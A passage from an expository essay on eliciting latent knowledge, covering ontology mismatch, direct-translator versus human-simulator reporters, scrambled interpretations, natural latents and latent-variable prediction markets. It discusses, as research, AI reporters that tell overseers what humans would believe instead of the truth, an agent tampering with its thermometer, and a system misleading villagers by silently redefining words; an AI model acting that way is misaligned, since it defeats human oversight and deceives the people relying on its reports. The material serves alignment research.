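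Christiano returned to the Center as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that the Center's plan depends on two bets. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding explanations for neural networks will be practical. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also sees a significant probability that, if the approach is going to fail, the Center will find out within 6 to 12 months.

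## When human words do not match the system's concepts

In the vault example, the predictor had variables for the diamond's position, so the owner could hope for a formal sentence that means "the diamond is in the vault." Another predictor might forecast the footage just as well without any variable that stands for a diamond. An ontology is the set of concepts a person or system uses to represent the world, and an ontology mismatch occurs when human concepts have no simple counterpart among the system's concepts. Overseers can still look up the price of a sentence that contains the word "diamond", but something has to determine what the word refers to inside the system.

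### From four cells to five

The earliest account of this problem known to Christiano and colleagues is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which deals with goals rather than questions. Suppose programmers tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and they define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything in its model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The programmers could avoid it by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which don't depend on the model, but the agent might then tamper with the thermometer instead of heating the room.

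His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action, a model has a table T with the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It also has a table A with the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Write T₀ and A₀ for the old model's tables, and T₁ and A₁ for the new model's. The method looks for a map F, which turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map G, which does the same in the other direction. A good pair of maps lets either model stand in for the other:

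T₁ ≈ G T₀ F and T₀ ≈ F T₁ G for every action,

A₁ ≈ A₀ F and A₀ ≈ A₁ G.

For example, G T₀ F translates a new state into old terms, applies the action by the old model's rules, and translates the result back. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The method measures each gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It then adjusts F and G to make the total as small as it can.

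De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can move left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten computer searches found this map:

| New cell | Old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
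| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The old goal gave cell 4 a value of 1 and every other cell 0. Translated through the map, it gives the new cell 5 a value of 1 and every other cell 0, so the agent still heads for the right end.

The same map can also translate beliefs, which changes what a price means. Suppose the system is certain that it is in the middle cell of five, and an overseer who still thinks in terms of four cells looks up the price of "the agent is in cell 2". Translated through F, the price is about 50 cents, only because the overseer's corridor has no matching cell. An overseer would normally take that price to mean that the system is unsure where it is.

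De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Christiano and colleagues raise a more serious objection, in which people's model of the vault is the old model and the predictor is the new one. In one of the predictor's states, a thief has rigged the camera to show a safe diamond. In people's model, the state that best predicts the same footage is "the diamond is safe". The method rewards a match between what the two models predict people will see, so it maps a well-hidden theft to that state, which is the human simulator's answer.

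### Three kinds of mismatch

Christiano and colleagues also connect their problem to the "pointers problem", which is to find the functions of variables in the world, or in another model of it, that correspond to the hidden variables in an agent's model. A person's concept of a diamond is a hidden variable because people infer diamonds from what they see and touch. The corresponding function may not exist, or may be very hard to find.

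Christiano and colleagues describe three ways in which an AI system's concepts could differ from ours. In the most familiar, the system uses a finer physics than people do. For example, people might think about solid objects and flowing liquids while the system tracks atoms, or people might use today's particle physics while the system describes the world as vibrating strings. They find this picture useful but don't think it is very likely. They also expect it to be one of the easier cases, because scientists who develop a finer theory can keep track of how it gives rise to familiar objects.

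A system could also use higher-level abstractions that people lack. For example, it might forecast politics decades ahead from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. Overseers might then ask whether the prime minister regretted a decision, which the system had never needed to work out. The system could still predict what she would say about the decision, so a reporter could easily learn to give that prediction as its answer.

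Christiano and colleagues worry most about structure that is tangled, rather than finer or more abstract than human thought. Their examples are rules for thinking that are mixed with beliefs about particular things, and networks of correlations with no hierarchy. When they looked at large language models in 2021, they recognised some of the computations but could not recognise many others. They add that these models might still mostly use human concepts that nobody has yet identified.

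In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) are more optimistic that an AI's concepts will usually match human ones. They point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if babies didn't already divide up the world much as adults do. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and engineers have successfully joined parts of different networks. This is good evidence that concepts often converge, but it doesn't show that they will converge for any particular word an overseer cares about.

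### Why a correct translation can be the longer one

Even when a correct translation exists, training may not find it. A direct translator needs a dictionary that maps each human concept to the matching pattern in the predictor, while a human simulator needs a model of how people reason. The dictionary seems shorter than the model of human reasoning, so developers might hope to get the direct translator by penalising complexity.

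Christiano and colleagues reply that the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning need not. Suppose someone asks how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid bodies, the dictionary must specify which bodies count as people. If it represents molecules, the dictionary must also specify which collections of molecules count as bodies. Atoms and fields would add further layers. With enough layers, the dictionary becomes longer than a description of how a human observer would count the people.

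They make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that evolves by three simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and explain these counts using a few types of object that stay still, flicker or drift across the grid. The direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each type of object, while the human simulator must store the rules by which people expect objects to behave.

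Suppose people have words for five types of object, a pattern takes one bit per cell to store, and the human rules take 100,000 bits. If each pattern has 1,000 cells, the dictionary takes 5,000 bits, so a preference for simplicity selects the direct translator. If each has a million cells, the dictionary takes 5 million bits, so the same preference selects the human simulator. A penalty on computing time can fail in the same way, because larger patterns take longer to check.

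Christiano and colleagues admit that the example with layers of physics is not especially realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity, but one plausible case is enough for their purposes.

A logical inductor can have the same bias. If the market settles bets on the diamond only on nights that people can check, the price on other nights depends on the starting weights of a trader that follows the diamond and a trader that imitates a human observer. An algorithm that lists short programs before long ones gives the shorter trader more weight, so the price will lean towards that trader's prediction, even if that trader imitates people.

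### Many meanings for the same true sentences

A translation can go wrong even if it does not imitate people. In logic, an interpretation assigns something to each word of a language, which makes each sentence true or false. Developers who train a translator on human answers are looking for an interpretation that makes those answers true of what the predictor represents, but many interpretations may do so.

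Suppose a jeweller owns a diamond and a glass replica. One of them is always in the vault and the other in the workshop, and they change places when the diamond needs cleaning. The jeweller's predictor tracks two objects, item 12 and item 31, and two places, place 1 and place 2. Here are two interpretations:

| Word | Intended interpretation | Scrambled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | item 12 | item 31 |
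| "the replica" | item 31 | item 12 |
| "the vault" | place 1 | place 2 |
| "the workshop" | place 2 | place 1 |

On an ordinary day, "The diamond is in the vault" is true under the intended interpretation because item 12 is in place 1, and true under the scrambled one because item 31 is in place 2. On a cleaning day, the items change places and the sentence is false under both. The interpretations also agree about where the replica is, so they agree on every sentence that people can build from these claims with "and", "or" and "not". The scrambled interpretation therefore gives every such sentence the correct truth value, even though it gives every word the wrong meaning.

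Then one night, for the first time, both items are in place 2, the workshop. The intended interpretation correctly makes "the diamond is in the vault" false, but the scrambled one makes it true.

Now suppose the predictor is unsure where the items will be tonight. It gives a 10% probability to the ordinary arrangement, 10% to the cleaning-day arrangement, 5% to both items being in place 1 and 75% to both being in place 2. The two interpretations produce these prices:

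| Sentence | Intended | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in the vault | 15 cents | 85 cents |
| The diamond is in the workshop | 85 cents | 15 cents |
| The diamond and the replica are both in the vault | 5 cents | 75 cents |

The prices in both columns are coherent. In each, the prices for the diamond's two possible places add up to a dollar, and the claim about both items costs no more than the claim about the diamond alone. A trader looking for inconsistent prices would find nothing to exploit. Coherence constrains how prices relate to each other, but it doesn't show what the words refer to.

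Christiano and colleagues suspect that this applies to consistency checks in general. For no wrong reporter to pass, the checks alone would have to determine the truth, and the researchers doubt that this is possible. When people choose between several consistent accounts, they also rely on assumptions, such as that simple models that have worked before will keep working.

Gödel's completeness theorem gives a general reason to expect unintended interpretations. It states that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is true under some interpretation, and logicians have procedures for constructing one. A large predictor has plenty of internal structure to use in such a construction. A translator could therefore predict what a person would say about tonight, then build a dictionary that makes that answer true. The translator would be honest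 in the narrow sense that it never contradicts its own dictionary.

This happens because all the feedback comes from people. A trainee interpreter working between French and German can be corrected by speakers of both languages. Here, the jeweller can say that an answer about the diamond is wrong, but there is no feedback from the predictor's side to show that item 31 was never a diamond.

### Ruling out the wrong interpretations

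More answers would help the jeweller, because a single day with both items in the workshop would rule out the scrambled interpretation if people knew about it. More answers are generally effective at ruling out coincidental matches. Suppose a predictor has 10,000 yes-or-no variables, and each wrong one matches any given human answer half the time by chance. After 20 answers, the expected number of wrong variables that match them all is about 0.01.

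But the new answers have to be about cases where the interpretations differ. If people have already said "the diamond is in the vault" and "if the diamond is in the vault, the alarm is on", then adding "the alarm is on" rules out no further interpretations, because any interpretation that makes the first two sentences true also makes the third true. More answers also can't rule out the human simulator's interpretation, because it fits even people's mistaken answers.

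Preferring simpler dictionaries rules out most of the contrived ones, such as one in which "diamond" means item 12 on weekdays and item 31 at weekends. It doesn't help decide between the jeweller's two interpretations, because each assigns four words to four things. When the correct dictionary is very long, as in the Game of Life with large patterns, preferring simplicity means favouring a wrong one.

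Developers could also examine what each variable does inside the predictor. If item 12 attracts thieves and can scratch glass, and item 31 does neither, then item 12 is probably the diamond. This is better than relying on human answers alone, because it also uses facts about the predictor. But structure alone can still leave the meaning unclear. For example, without its labels, a model of planets orbiting the sun looks much like the early model of electrons orbiting a nucleus.

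One proposal from Christiano and colleagues is to reward a reporter for depending on the predictor's structure. A direct translator gives nonsense if somebody rearranges the predictor's variables, whereas a human simulator needs only the predicted footage and works with any predictor that produces it. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by first checking that it has the original predictor and giving nonsense answers if it doesn't. This check is easy when the predictor has a short description, as a predictor for the Game of Life might, even if it tracks a huge number of cells.

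Another option is to train the reporter on the judgements of experts in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a neural network produce its outputs. The experts would say what groups of variables represent, starting with small groups, and the reporter would learn to do the same for larger ones. It would also learn any mistakes the experts regularly made. Christiano and colleagues point out that the experts need a way to decide which interpretation is correct. When a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network, a reporter can more or less invent the structure the experts are looking for.

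A term's history may help show what it means when its present use does not. On one philosophical view, "Neptune" refers to the planet because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers learned the name from earlier ones. Developers could similarly record when each variable appeared during a predictor's training. If item 12 appeared when the training data first included the diamond's delivery, and item 31 appeared when the data first included the replica's arrival, the jeweller would have a good reason to reject the scrambled interpretation.

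But a variable can change its role after it appears, as a name can. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out in 1973 that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding. Training might also reorganise a network's concepts so thoroughly that nobody could trace the old ones. A variable's history therefore gives developers a good starting guess, which they would have to keep checking as training continued.

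People might also recognise the right translation when they saw it. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe hand us the code. Discovering the universe's rules by ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years, but with the code we might find the part that corresponds to everyday life within a few years and be sure we had found it. They think this is plausible but are not satisfied with it, because nobody has described how people would check such a match for an arbitrary predictor. Without that description, developers can't train a reporter to pass the check.

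### Extending a word safely from examples

Each of these checks makes a wrong interpretation less likely, but none guarantees a right one. Arguably, no method could do so from a limited set of examples.

An automated ontology identifier is a method that takes a predictor and human answers from an "easy set" and produces a reporter that answers yes or no. The easy set contains only cases that people can recognise as easy and always answer correctly. The method must guarantee that the reporter is safe, meaning it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may answer "no" when the true answer is "yes". It must also guarantee that the reporter generalises, meaning it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

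Because every new "yes" from such a method is certain to be correct, the developers can add those cases to the easy set, train another predictor and run the method again. If they can always find a predictor whose internal computations are useful enough for the next step, the process can stop only when no unanswered cases remain. Guaranteeing a little generalisation would then be enough to guarantee correct answers in every case.

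This seems too good to be true, because some cases are so unfamiliar that people would have to decide how to extend their concepts. Suppose an AI surgeon proposes to replace every molecule in a dog's body with its mirror image. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because it could not digest ordinary food. The reporter would have to determine whether this dog counts as healthy. Some similar changes are harmless, such as turning the dog to face the other way or making a mirror image of a diamond. To tell which changes matter, the reporter would need information about what people want from a healthy dog, but the training examples contained only plain factual answers. The method would have to learn people's values from data that contains no information about them, or else learn where to stop extending a concept, which seems to require learning the same values.

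The argument is informal and has several weak points. One is the claim that repeated progress leads to complete success. Suppose a method can determine whether any essay of up to 1,000 characters is about astrology. Each round extends the method to essays one character longer, but only if the extra characters are blank spaces at the end. The method then improves forever without ever being able to classify an essay with 1,001 characters of actual text. The argument would need a stronger guarantee, such as each round resolving a fixed share of the remaining cases.

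The argument also assumes that a useful predictor is available in every round. If the cases include ones where "healthy" has no clear meaning, there is little reason to believe this. If they include only clear cases, the method may not need to know anything about values. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" about the mirror-image dog, and the owner could choose a different operation. Christiano and colleagues similarly argue about their own problem that if it is ever unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so an overseer can reject the plan without a precise answer. But someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would not see the operation as ambiguous, so the reporter would have to detect the ambiguity for them.

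A real method also could not be certain of each new answer. If it adds one answer per round, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is slightly below one half after 69 rounds. The developers could accept only answers that several separately trained reporters agree on, but this helps little if the reporters all make the same mistakes.

A simpler argument reaches much of the same conclusion without any repetition. If two possible worlds contain the same easy cases but differ on a hard one, no method can tell from the easy cases which world is the actual one, so a safe method must answer "no". Learning from examples is still possible, since people learn what cats are from a few cats, but they do so without a guarantee. A guarantee requires something besides the examples, such as an assumption about how the concept relates to the evidence.

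### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell make an assumption of this kind. Suppose an engineer and an AI system make identical predictions about two sensor readings from a pump, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the readings using a hidden variable, but the two variables may be completely different. The engineer's variable, Λ, represents whether a bearing is good or worn. Under what conditions can she be sure that Λ is a function of the AI's hidden variable, whatever that variable is?

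Wentworth and Lorell use two conditions. A hidden variable satisfies mediation if the readings are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

It satisfies redundancy if either reading alone is enough to determine it, so that for some functions f₁ and f₂,

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1.

A variable that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent ("latent" means hidden). The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one portion give us no further information about a distant one.

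Assume both hidden variables satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the engineer can be sure of a translation if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy. To see why redundancy is enough, fix any value of the AI's variable. The readings are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So each value of the AI's variable goes with a single value of Λ.

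To see why redundancy is necessary, suppose the AI uses the reading X₁ as its hidden variable. This satisfies mediation, because X₁ cannot vary with X₂ once X₁ is known. The engineer's variable must then be a function of X₁. The AI could equally have used X₂, so her variable must also be a function of X₂.

For example, suppose a bearing is as likely to be good as worn. Each of two sensors shows a random whole number from 1 to 6 if the bearing is good and from 7 to 12 if it is worn, and the two numbers are otherwise unrelated. "Worn" is a natural latent, since you can determine it from either number alone. If the AI has no concept of wear and uses only the first sensor's number, the engineer can translate "the bearing is worn" as "the first sensor's number is above 6".

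Suppose instead that a worn bearing produces numbers from 4 to 9. Mediation still holds, but redundancy fails, because a 4, 5 or 6 could come from either kind of bearing. These numbers appear half the time, and each leaves the chance of wear at 50%. If the AI uses only the first sensor's number, then in those cases its model doesn't contain the answer to the engineer's question, so no dictionary could extract it.

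In practice, most interesting concepts satisfy the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell show that their result still holds approximately in such cases. If each reading leaves little uncertainty about the engineer's variable, the AI's variable also leaves little. Their example is a coin of unknown bias, tossed in two batches of 1,000. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two batches have the same majority about 98% of the time. The majority side is therefore almost redundant across the batches, and anyone who knows the coin's bias can nearly always predict it.

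Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either observation alone and accounts for everything the two have in common. The theorem also requires the two models to agree on their predictions and on how to divide the evidence into parts. It shows that a translation exists, but not how to find it or how long it might be. The correct dictionary could still have 5 million entries, and the developers could end up with a shorter, wrong one that fits all their examples.

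The approximate version protects least against rare deceptions. Suppose a thief takes the diamond on one night in a thousand, at random, and the footage never shows it. The footage then leaves an average uncertainty of only about 0.011 bits about whether the diamond is in the vault, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. By this measure, "the diamond is in the vault" is nearly redundant. But a translation with an error that small could still be wrong on every night when there is a theft. The owner could use other evidence instead, such as the pedestal's scale and a chemical test of the stone, but the exact guarantee would cover the word "diamond" only if each revealed every theft on its own.

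## Beliefs in concepts that no question names

An owner who asks about a diamond has a word for what she wants to protect, but a system may also use concepts that nobody has named. Overseers can therefore ask a clear question, translate it correctly, read an accurate price and still miss the most important belief.

### One price, two prospects

Jade is a hard, fine-grained rock made of either jadeite or nephrite, according to the Fitzwilliam Museum's catalogue entry *Jade*. These are different minerals, but nobody could tell them apart until the French chemist Alexis Damour did in 1863, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jade* by the gem dealer Skyjems.

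Suppose that in 1763 somebody keeps a lump of jade in a vault run by a market-based AI. The lump is jadeite. The traders have worked out that there are two minerals, and the system is considering a plan that might turn one into the other. The owner looks up the price of "the jade will be in the vault tomorrow". Here are two markets she might be consulting:

| Sentence | Jadeite market | Nephrite market |
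|---|---|---|
| There will be jadeite in the vault | 98 cents | 1 cent |
| There will be nephrite in the vault | 1 cent | 98 cents |
| The jade will be in the vault | 99 cents | 99 cents |

She sees 99 cents in both cases. Suppose that people will one day depend on a medicine made from jadeite, and that nephrite is useless for it. The plan is then very probably fine if she has the jadeite market, but very probably a disaster if she has the nephrite market. Her question would not seem ambiguous to her, and her word refers to exactly what she means by it, unlike in the scrambled interpretations of "the diamond".

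Coherence allows this because it requires only that when an event is split into mutually exclusive parts, the prices of the parts add up to the price of the whole. Any one part can have any price from zero up to that total. Asking about more events fixes more prices, but the price of each of the finest events the owner can describe can still be divided in any way among its parts.

How much this matters depends on what she values. Let A₁, …, Aₘ be those finest events, and suppose the outcomes inside Aᵢ are worth between lᵢ and hᵢ to her. All she can conclude from her prices is that the plan's expected value lies between

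P(A₁)l₁ + … + P(Aₘ)lₘ and P(A₁)h₁ + … + P(Aₘ)hₘ.

If jadeite is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, the range runs from 0 to 0.99. If she can describe everything except which way round the stone lies, the range shrinks to a single value and her prices are enough. Coarse questions are therefore a problem only when something people value varies within an event they cannot divide.

### Beliefs, information and knowledge

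"Eliciting latent knowledge" can refer to three goals that differ greatly in difficulty. The easiest is to get the system's beliefs on questions people can already ask, whether or not those beliefs are true. A more ambitious goal is to get everything the system believes, in full detail, or at least a warning when an answer leaves something out. The most ambitious is to do that and also check that the beliefs are true.

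If the translation is correct, a price list achieves the easiest goal, and the owner of the jade gets an honest answer of 99%. But only the fuller answer, "99%, nearly all of it on nephrite", would have protected her.

Checking the system's beliefs would also protect the overseer against its mistakes, such as wrongly expecting the stone to stay jadeite. But a checker that can correct a very capable system has to do science at least as well as the system does, and someone then has to check the checker. A market does some of this checking for settled sentences, because traders who are wrong about them lose money. If the overseer mainly fears that the system will knowingly carry out a bad plan, the middle goal is arguably enough, since the system's beliefs include the plan's expected effects.

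That goal is still much harder than the easiest one. Everything the system believes includes an enormous amount that nobody needs to know, and the overseers want the beliefs that would change their minds.

### Can a rich language name every concept?

A defender of prices can answer that the traded language already has a sentence for jadeite. A language as rich as arithmetic can describe any program, including the one a trader uses to tell the two minerals apart, so the market can price a sentence about that program's output.

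This is correct, so the owner's vocabulary does not limit what the market can express. But she still has to choose the sentence. Suppose she can establish just five yes-or-no facts about a stone: whether it is heavy for its size, fibrous, translucent, green, and hard enough to scratch glass. These facts can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways. A compound claim about them, such as "it is heavy and either green or not fibrous", is true for some of the 32 combinations and false for the rest, so there are 2³² distinct claims, or about 4.3 billion. Reading their prices at one a second would take her 136 years.

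She could save most of this time by getting the prices of the 32 combinations and adding them to find the price of any compound claim. But addition gives her no reason to care about one claim rather than another. Jadeite might correspond roughly to seven of the 32 combinations, yet the prices don't show that those seven belong together.

She could also search through programs in order of length and look up what the market expects each to output. This would work well for a concept with a short definition, but a program that recognises a mineral from raw sensor readings may be long, and there are about a million times as many programs of 40 bits as of 20. Even if she reached the right one, she would see a page of code with a price of 1 cent and would not know that this was the most important price on the list.

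### What shows up in observations

She may not need the concept if she can ask about its effects. Jadeite is usually denser than nephrite, so suppose there is a weighing test that 90% of jadeite stones pass and only 20% of nephrite stones do. If an empty vault counts as a failure, the price of "the stone will pass the test" is

0.98 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.884 in the jadeite market,

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.205 in the nephrite market.

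An owner in 1763 could understand this question. If her stone passed the test last week and the market gives it a 20.5% chance of passing after the plan, she has good reason to suspect that the plan will change the stone.

She could do even better by asking about whatever she ultimately wants. If the medicine works only with jadeite, then "the patients will recover" will have very different prices in the two markets, and she doesn't need to know why. This reply is strong and probably covers many of the cases people worry about. Someone always has to ask the question, though, and the approach helps less when the effects are remote, when someone could fake the measurement of recovery, or when nobody has yet thought of the medicine.

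In closely related work, philosophers of science have asked how much of a theory remains if one removes all its words for things nobody can observe. The logician William Craig proved in 1953 that all its observable consequences can remain. If a computer can list everything that a theory of minerals implies, one can build a new theory from the implications that use only observational words. The nth of these becomes an axiom by being written n times, joined by "and". A computer can then check whether a sentence is an axiom by counting the repetitions and running the list that far. The new theory never mentions jadeite, but it implies exactly the same observational sentences as the old one.

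Craig's theorem is about what a theory implies with certainty, but the calculation above does the same for probabilities. It adds up the chances over both minerals to get a price for the test by itself. Doing this for every combination of tests gives a complete forecast of what people will observe without mentioning minerals.

The organisation disappears, because Craig's axioms are an endless list of separate facts. Someone who has the concept of jadeite can use three tests to identify a stone and then predict the results of a hundred others. An owner with only the list cannot do this, so after looking up the results of ten tests she cannot tell which of the remaining results would alarm her.

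In 1929, Frank Ramsey, who devised the betting argument for the laws of probability, had suggested a different way to remove theoretical words. He replaced each one with "there is something that…". The theory of jade becomes "there are two kinds of jade, and 90% of stones of one kind pass the test, while 20% of the other kind do". This "Ramsey sentence" has the same observable consequences as the original and keeps the idea that a hidden division explains the results. The market could price it, and an owner could understand it without having heard of jadeite.

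But such sentences can be true too easily. If 110 of 200 stones pass, we can put 90 that pass and 10 that fail in one pile, and the other 20 that pass and 80 that fail in another. These piles fit the Ramsey sentence whatever the stones are made of. The mathematician Max Newman raised this kind of objection against Bertrand Russell in 1928. To rule out arbitrary piles, the sentence has to restrict which groupings count as kinds, for example to those that a short program can pick out from other measurements.

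Two markets could also agree on every sentence about observations and still disagree about an unnamed concept. No observation would then favour either market. The disagreement would be harmless for most purposes, but not if the concept concerned, say, whether an animal that shows no sign of pain is in pain.

### Searching for the sentence that changes the decision

Overseers could use the system's own decisions to guide the search. Suppose the system gives 100 points to an outcome with jadeite in the vault and none to any other. It can carry out the plan or choose a cautious alternative worth 60 points for certain. The plan is worth 98 points at the jadeite market's prices, so the system carries it out, but only 1 point at the nephrite market's prices, so the system rejects it. Overseers who altered one price at a time, keeping the rest coherent, would find that changing the price of the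 jadeite sentence reverses the decision, while changing the price of a sentence about the colour of the vault door does not.

It is important to alter prices here, instead of looking for facts that the system would benefit from learning. In the nephrite market, the system is already 99% sure that there will be no jadeite. If it could learn the truth before choosing, its expected score would rise only from 60 to

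0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4.

If the system considered the sentence equally likely to be true or false, the score would rise to 80. A search for valuable information would skip this sentence because the system is confident about it.

The search would select some useless sentences. For example, "The plan is better than the alternative" affects the decision as much as any sentence could, but the owner learns nothing from it. The search would have to exclude sentences about the plan's value and favour short ones about things people can measure.

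A worse problem arises if the system is just following the owner's instructions. Suppose she has told it, in the language of 1763, to keep the jade in the vault. Jadeite and nephrite are then both worth 100 points to the system, the plan is worth 99 points in either market, and changing the split makes no difference. The search therefore finds nothing in the case it was meant to help with. It can uncover distinctions that matter to the system, which would be useful if the system secretly preferred nephrite, but it can't uncover distinctions that matter only to people.

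The owner could instead search for sentences whose prices most affect a result she cares about, such as whether patients recover. This would find the jadeite sentence even if the system were indifferent, but she would still need to name that result.

### Markets in hidden variables

*Latent variables for prediction markets* (tailcalled, 2023) proposes another approach, which is to let traders bet directly on a hidden variable. The proposal is for ordinary prediction markets, where the rules for settling a bet often don't match what people want to know. In its example, a market on when AI will be able to code as well as people could be settled by a benchmark, a programming competition, a particular blogger's verdict or a 50% fall in the number of human software engineers, but each of these might be misleading on its own. The proposal treats all four as noisy signs of a single hidden variable.

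In the version with a fixed number of hidden kinds, the market's probability for a set of results x₁, …, xₙ is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σₖ P(Y = k) × P(x₁ | Y = k) × … × P(xₙ | Y = k),

where Y is the hidden kind. Traders can bet on how likely each kind is, or on how strongly a kind is linked to one of the signs. An expert on a benchmark can correct the second sort of number without having any opinion on the first. The model is also compact. A full set of probabilities for five yes-or-no tests needs 31 independent numbers, whereas a model with two hidden kinds needs only 11: one for the mix of kinds and two for each test.

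Nobody has to decide what Y is. When the visible results come in, the market pays each trader according to how much the trader raised the log probability of those results. Suppose a trader moves the prices from the nephrite market's to the jadeite market's. If the stone then passes the weighing test, the trader gains log(0.884/0.205), or about 1.46 points. If it fails, the trader loses about 1.92. The trader therefore profits or loses from a belief about jadeite, even though the market's organisers have never heard of it.

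Correlations between tests are what reveal the hidden division. Suppose a shipment contains equal numbers of jadeite and nephrite stones, and there are two tests, each of which 90% of the jadeite and 20% of the nephrite would pass. Within each mineral, the results are independent. For a stone drawn at random, the price of passing either test is 55 cents. If jade were all one kind and the tests were unrelated, the price of passing both would be about 30 cents. The market instead prices it at

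0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.425,

or 42.5 cents. Someone who knew nothing about minerals could see from the gap that the two results have something in common.

Two tests are not enough to recover the two kinds, because they supply three independent numbers and the model needs five. Three tests supply seven, which is how many the model then needs. *Latent variables for prediction markets* recommends at least three signs for a related reason. If two signs agree imperfectly, nothing determines which one follows the hidden variable more closely. More signs also leave less ambiguity about what the variable is.

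Even then, the market does not determine what the two kinds mean, because traders can swap their labels throughout without changing any forecast or payment. Somebody also has to choose how many kinds there are. If the creator of a market on the war in Ukraine offers only "Ukraine wins" and "Russia wins", a trader who expects a stalemate has to use one of them to represent it. Letting traders add their own outcomes could make the market messy, and keeping each trader's additions private would stop others from learning from them.

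The main limit for the owner of the jade is that a hidden variable can reflect only what the chosen tests have in common, so it will not separate jadeite from nephrite if none of the tests do. Choosing tests is still easier than guessing the concept. She could include hundreds of routine measurements without knowing which ones matter, and see whether they fall into groups she cannot explain.

The proposal came with a working demonstration. In a later review, its author was somewhat less excited about it, having come to doubt the value of eliciting information in itself and to think that people mainly need help tracing outcomes to their root causes. The author still called these markets the major next step for people who want better forecasts, but wrote as if they might never be implemented.

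### An alert for answers that depend on finer concepts

A more direct remedy is for the system to warn people when an answer depends on distinctions they do not make. The owner of the jade would hear "yes, but this leaves out details that you cannot yet describe". One procedure for producing such a warning goes as follows:

1. List the ways in which people might refine their concepts, perhaps with a weight for how likely they are to adopt each one.
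2. Work out the probability of each possible answer under every refinement.
3. If an answer's probability hardly varies, average the values and reply as usual.
4. If it varies a lot, give the best answer in people's present language and add the alert.

Suppose "jade" might come to mean only jadeite or only nephrite, and each sense gets equal weight. In the nephrite market, the probability that the jade will be in the vault is 1% in the jadeite sense and 98% in the nephrite sense. The average is 49.5% and the standard deviation is 48.5 percentage points, so the owner gets an alert. For "the vault door will be shut", the probabilities might be 98% if "shut" comes to mean closed and 97% if it comes to mean locked, so she gets a plain answer.

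In the jadeite market, the same two values are swapped, so she gets the same alert even though her stone is probably safe. The alert shows that she needs to find out more, but not whether her plan is good.

It could also go off far too often, because almost any word has narrower possible meanings. "There is a cat in the room" is false if "cat" comes to mean only tabby cats and the cat is black. The procedure must therefore concentrate on refinements that people would have good reason to adopt, and identifying those involves judgements about what people value. The list can also be long, since a concept that covers ten finer kinds has 1,023 possible narrower or equal meanings, one for each non-empty selection of the ten.

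Developers could try to train this behaviour by asking experts to answer questions as if for people with coarser concepts, such as people in 1763. The experts would know about jadeite and could say when an answer conceals something. This would at least provide test cases with known results, but the system would also have to behave the same way with concepts the experts lack.

Alerts create more problems as systems become more capable. A system that understands far more than its overseers will attach an alert to most of its interesting plans. Overseers who approve those plans anyway have given up oversight, but if they reject them all, the system can do little that human experts could not. An alert is most useful if it starts an investigation. Ideally, the system would then teach people the missing concept, and researchers have begun to test this kind of teaching.

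The system could mislead people if it adopted the better concepts itself and answered in those terms, though this might seem simpler. Suppose the people in a village do not distinguish moonshine from water and call both "water". A villager asks the system to guard a bottle of moonshine in a vault, and a robber is going to swap it for a bottle of H₂O. The villager asks whether there will still be a bottle of water in the vault. The system has refined "water" to mean H₂O, so it answers "yes". This is true in the system's improved language, but the villager wrongly concludes that nothing will have changed.

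"Yes" is also true in the villager's own language, in which both liquids are water. Under the alert procedure, though, the system would detect that the answer is false if "water" comes to mean moonshine, and would add a warning. If a system changes the meanings of words without warning, people can rely less and less on its familiar-sounding answers as its language develops.

### What should change when people gain a concept

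Suppose the owner learns the word "jadeite". The traders already use the distinction, so she can look up the price of the new sentence. But to update her own beliefs, she has to divide the probability she gave to "jade" between two possibilities she had never considered. Ordinary Bayesian updating has no rule for this, because it only covers learning that a possibility one had already considered is true.

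Karni and Vierø (2010) gave the best-known rule in *Reverse Bayesianism*. They describe a state of the world by listing what each available action would lead to. With two actions and two possible results, there are four states. If people discover a third action, each state splits into two, making eight. A new way of testing stones is a discovery of this sort, because each old state splits into one where the stone passes and one where it fails.

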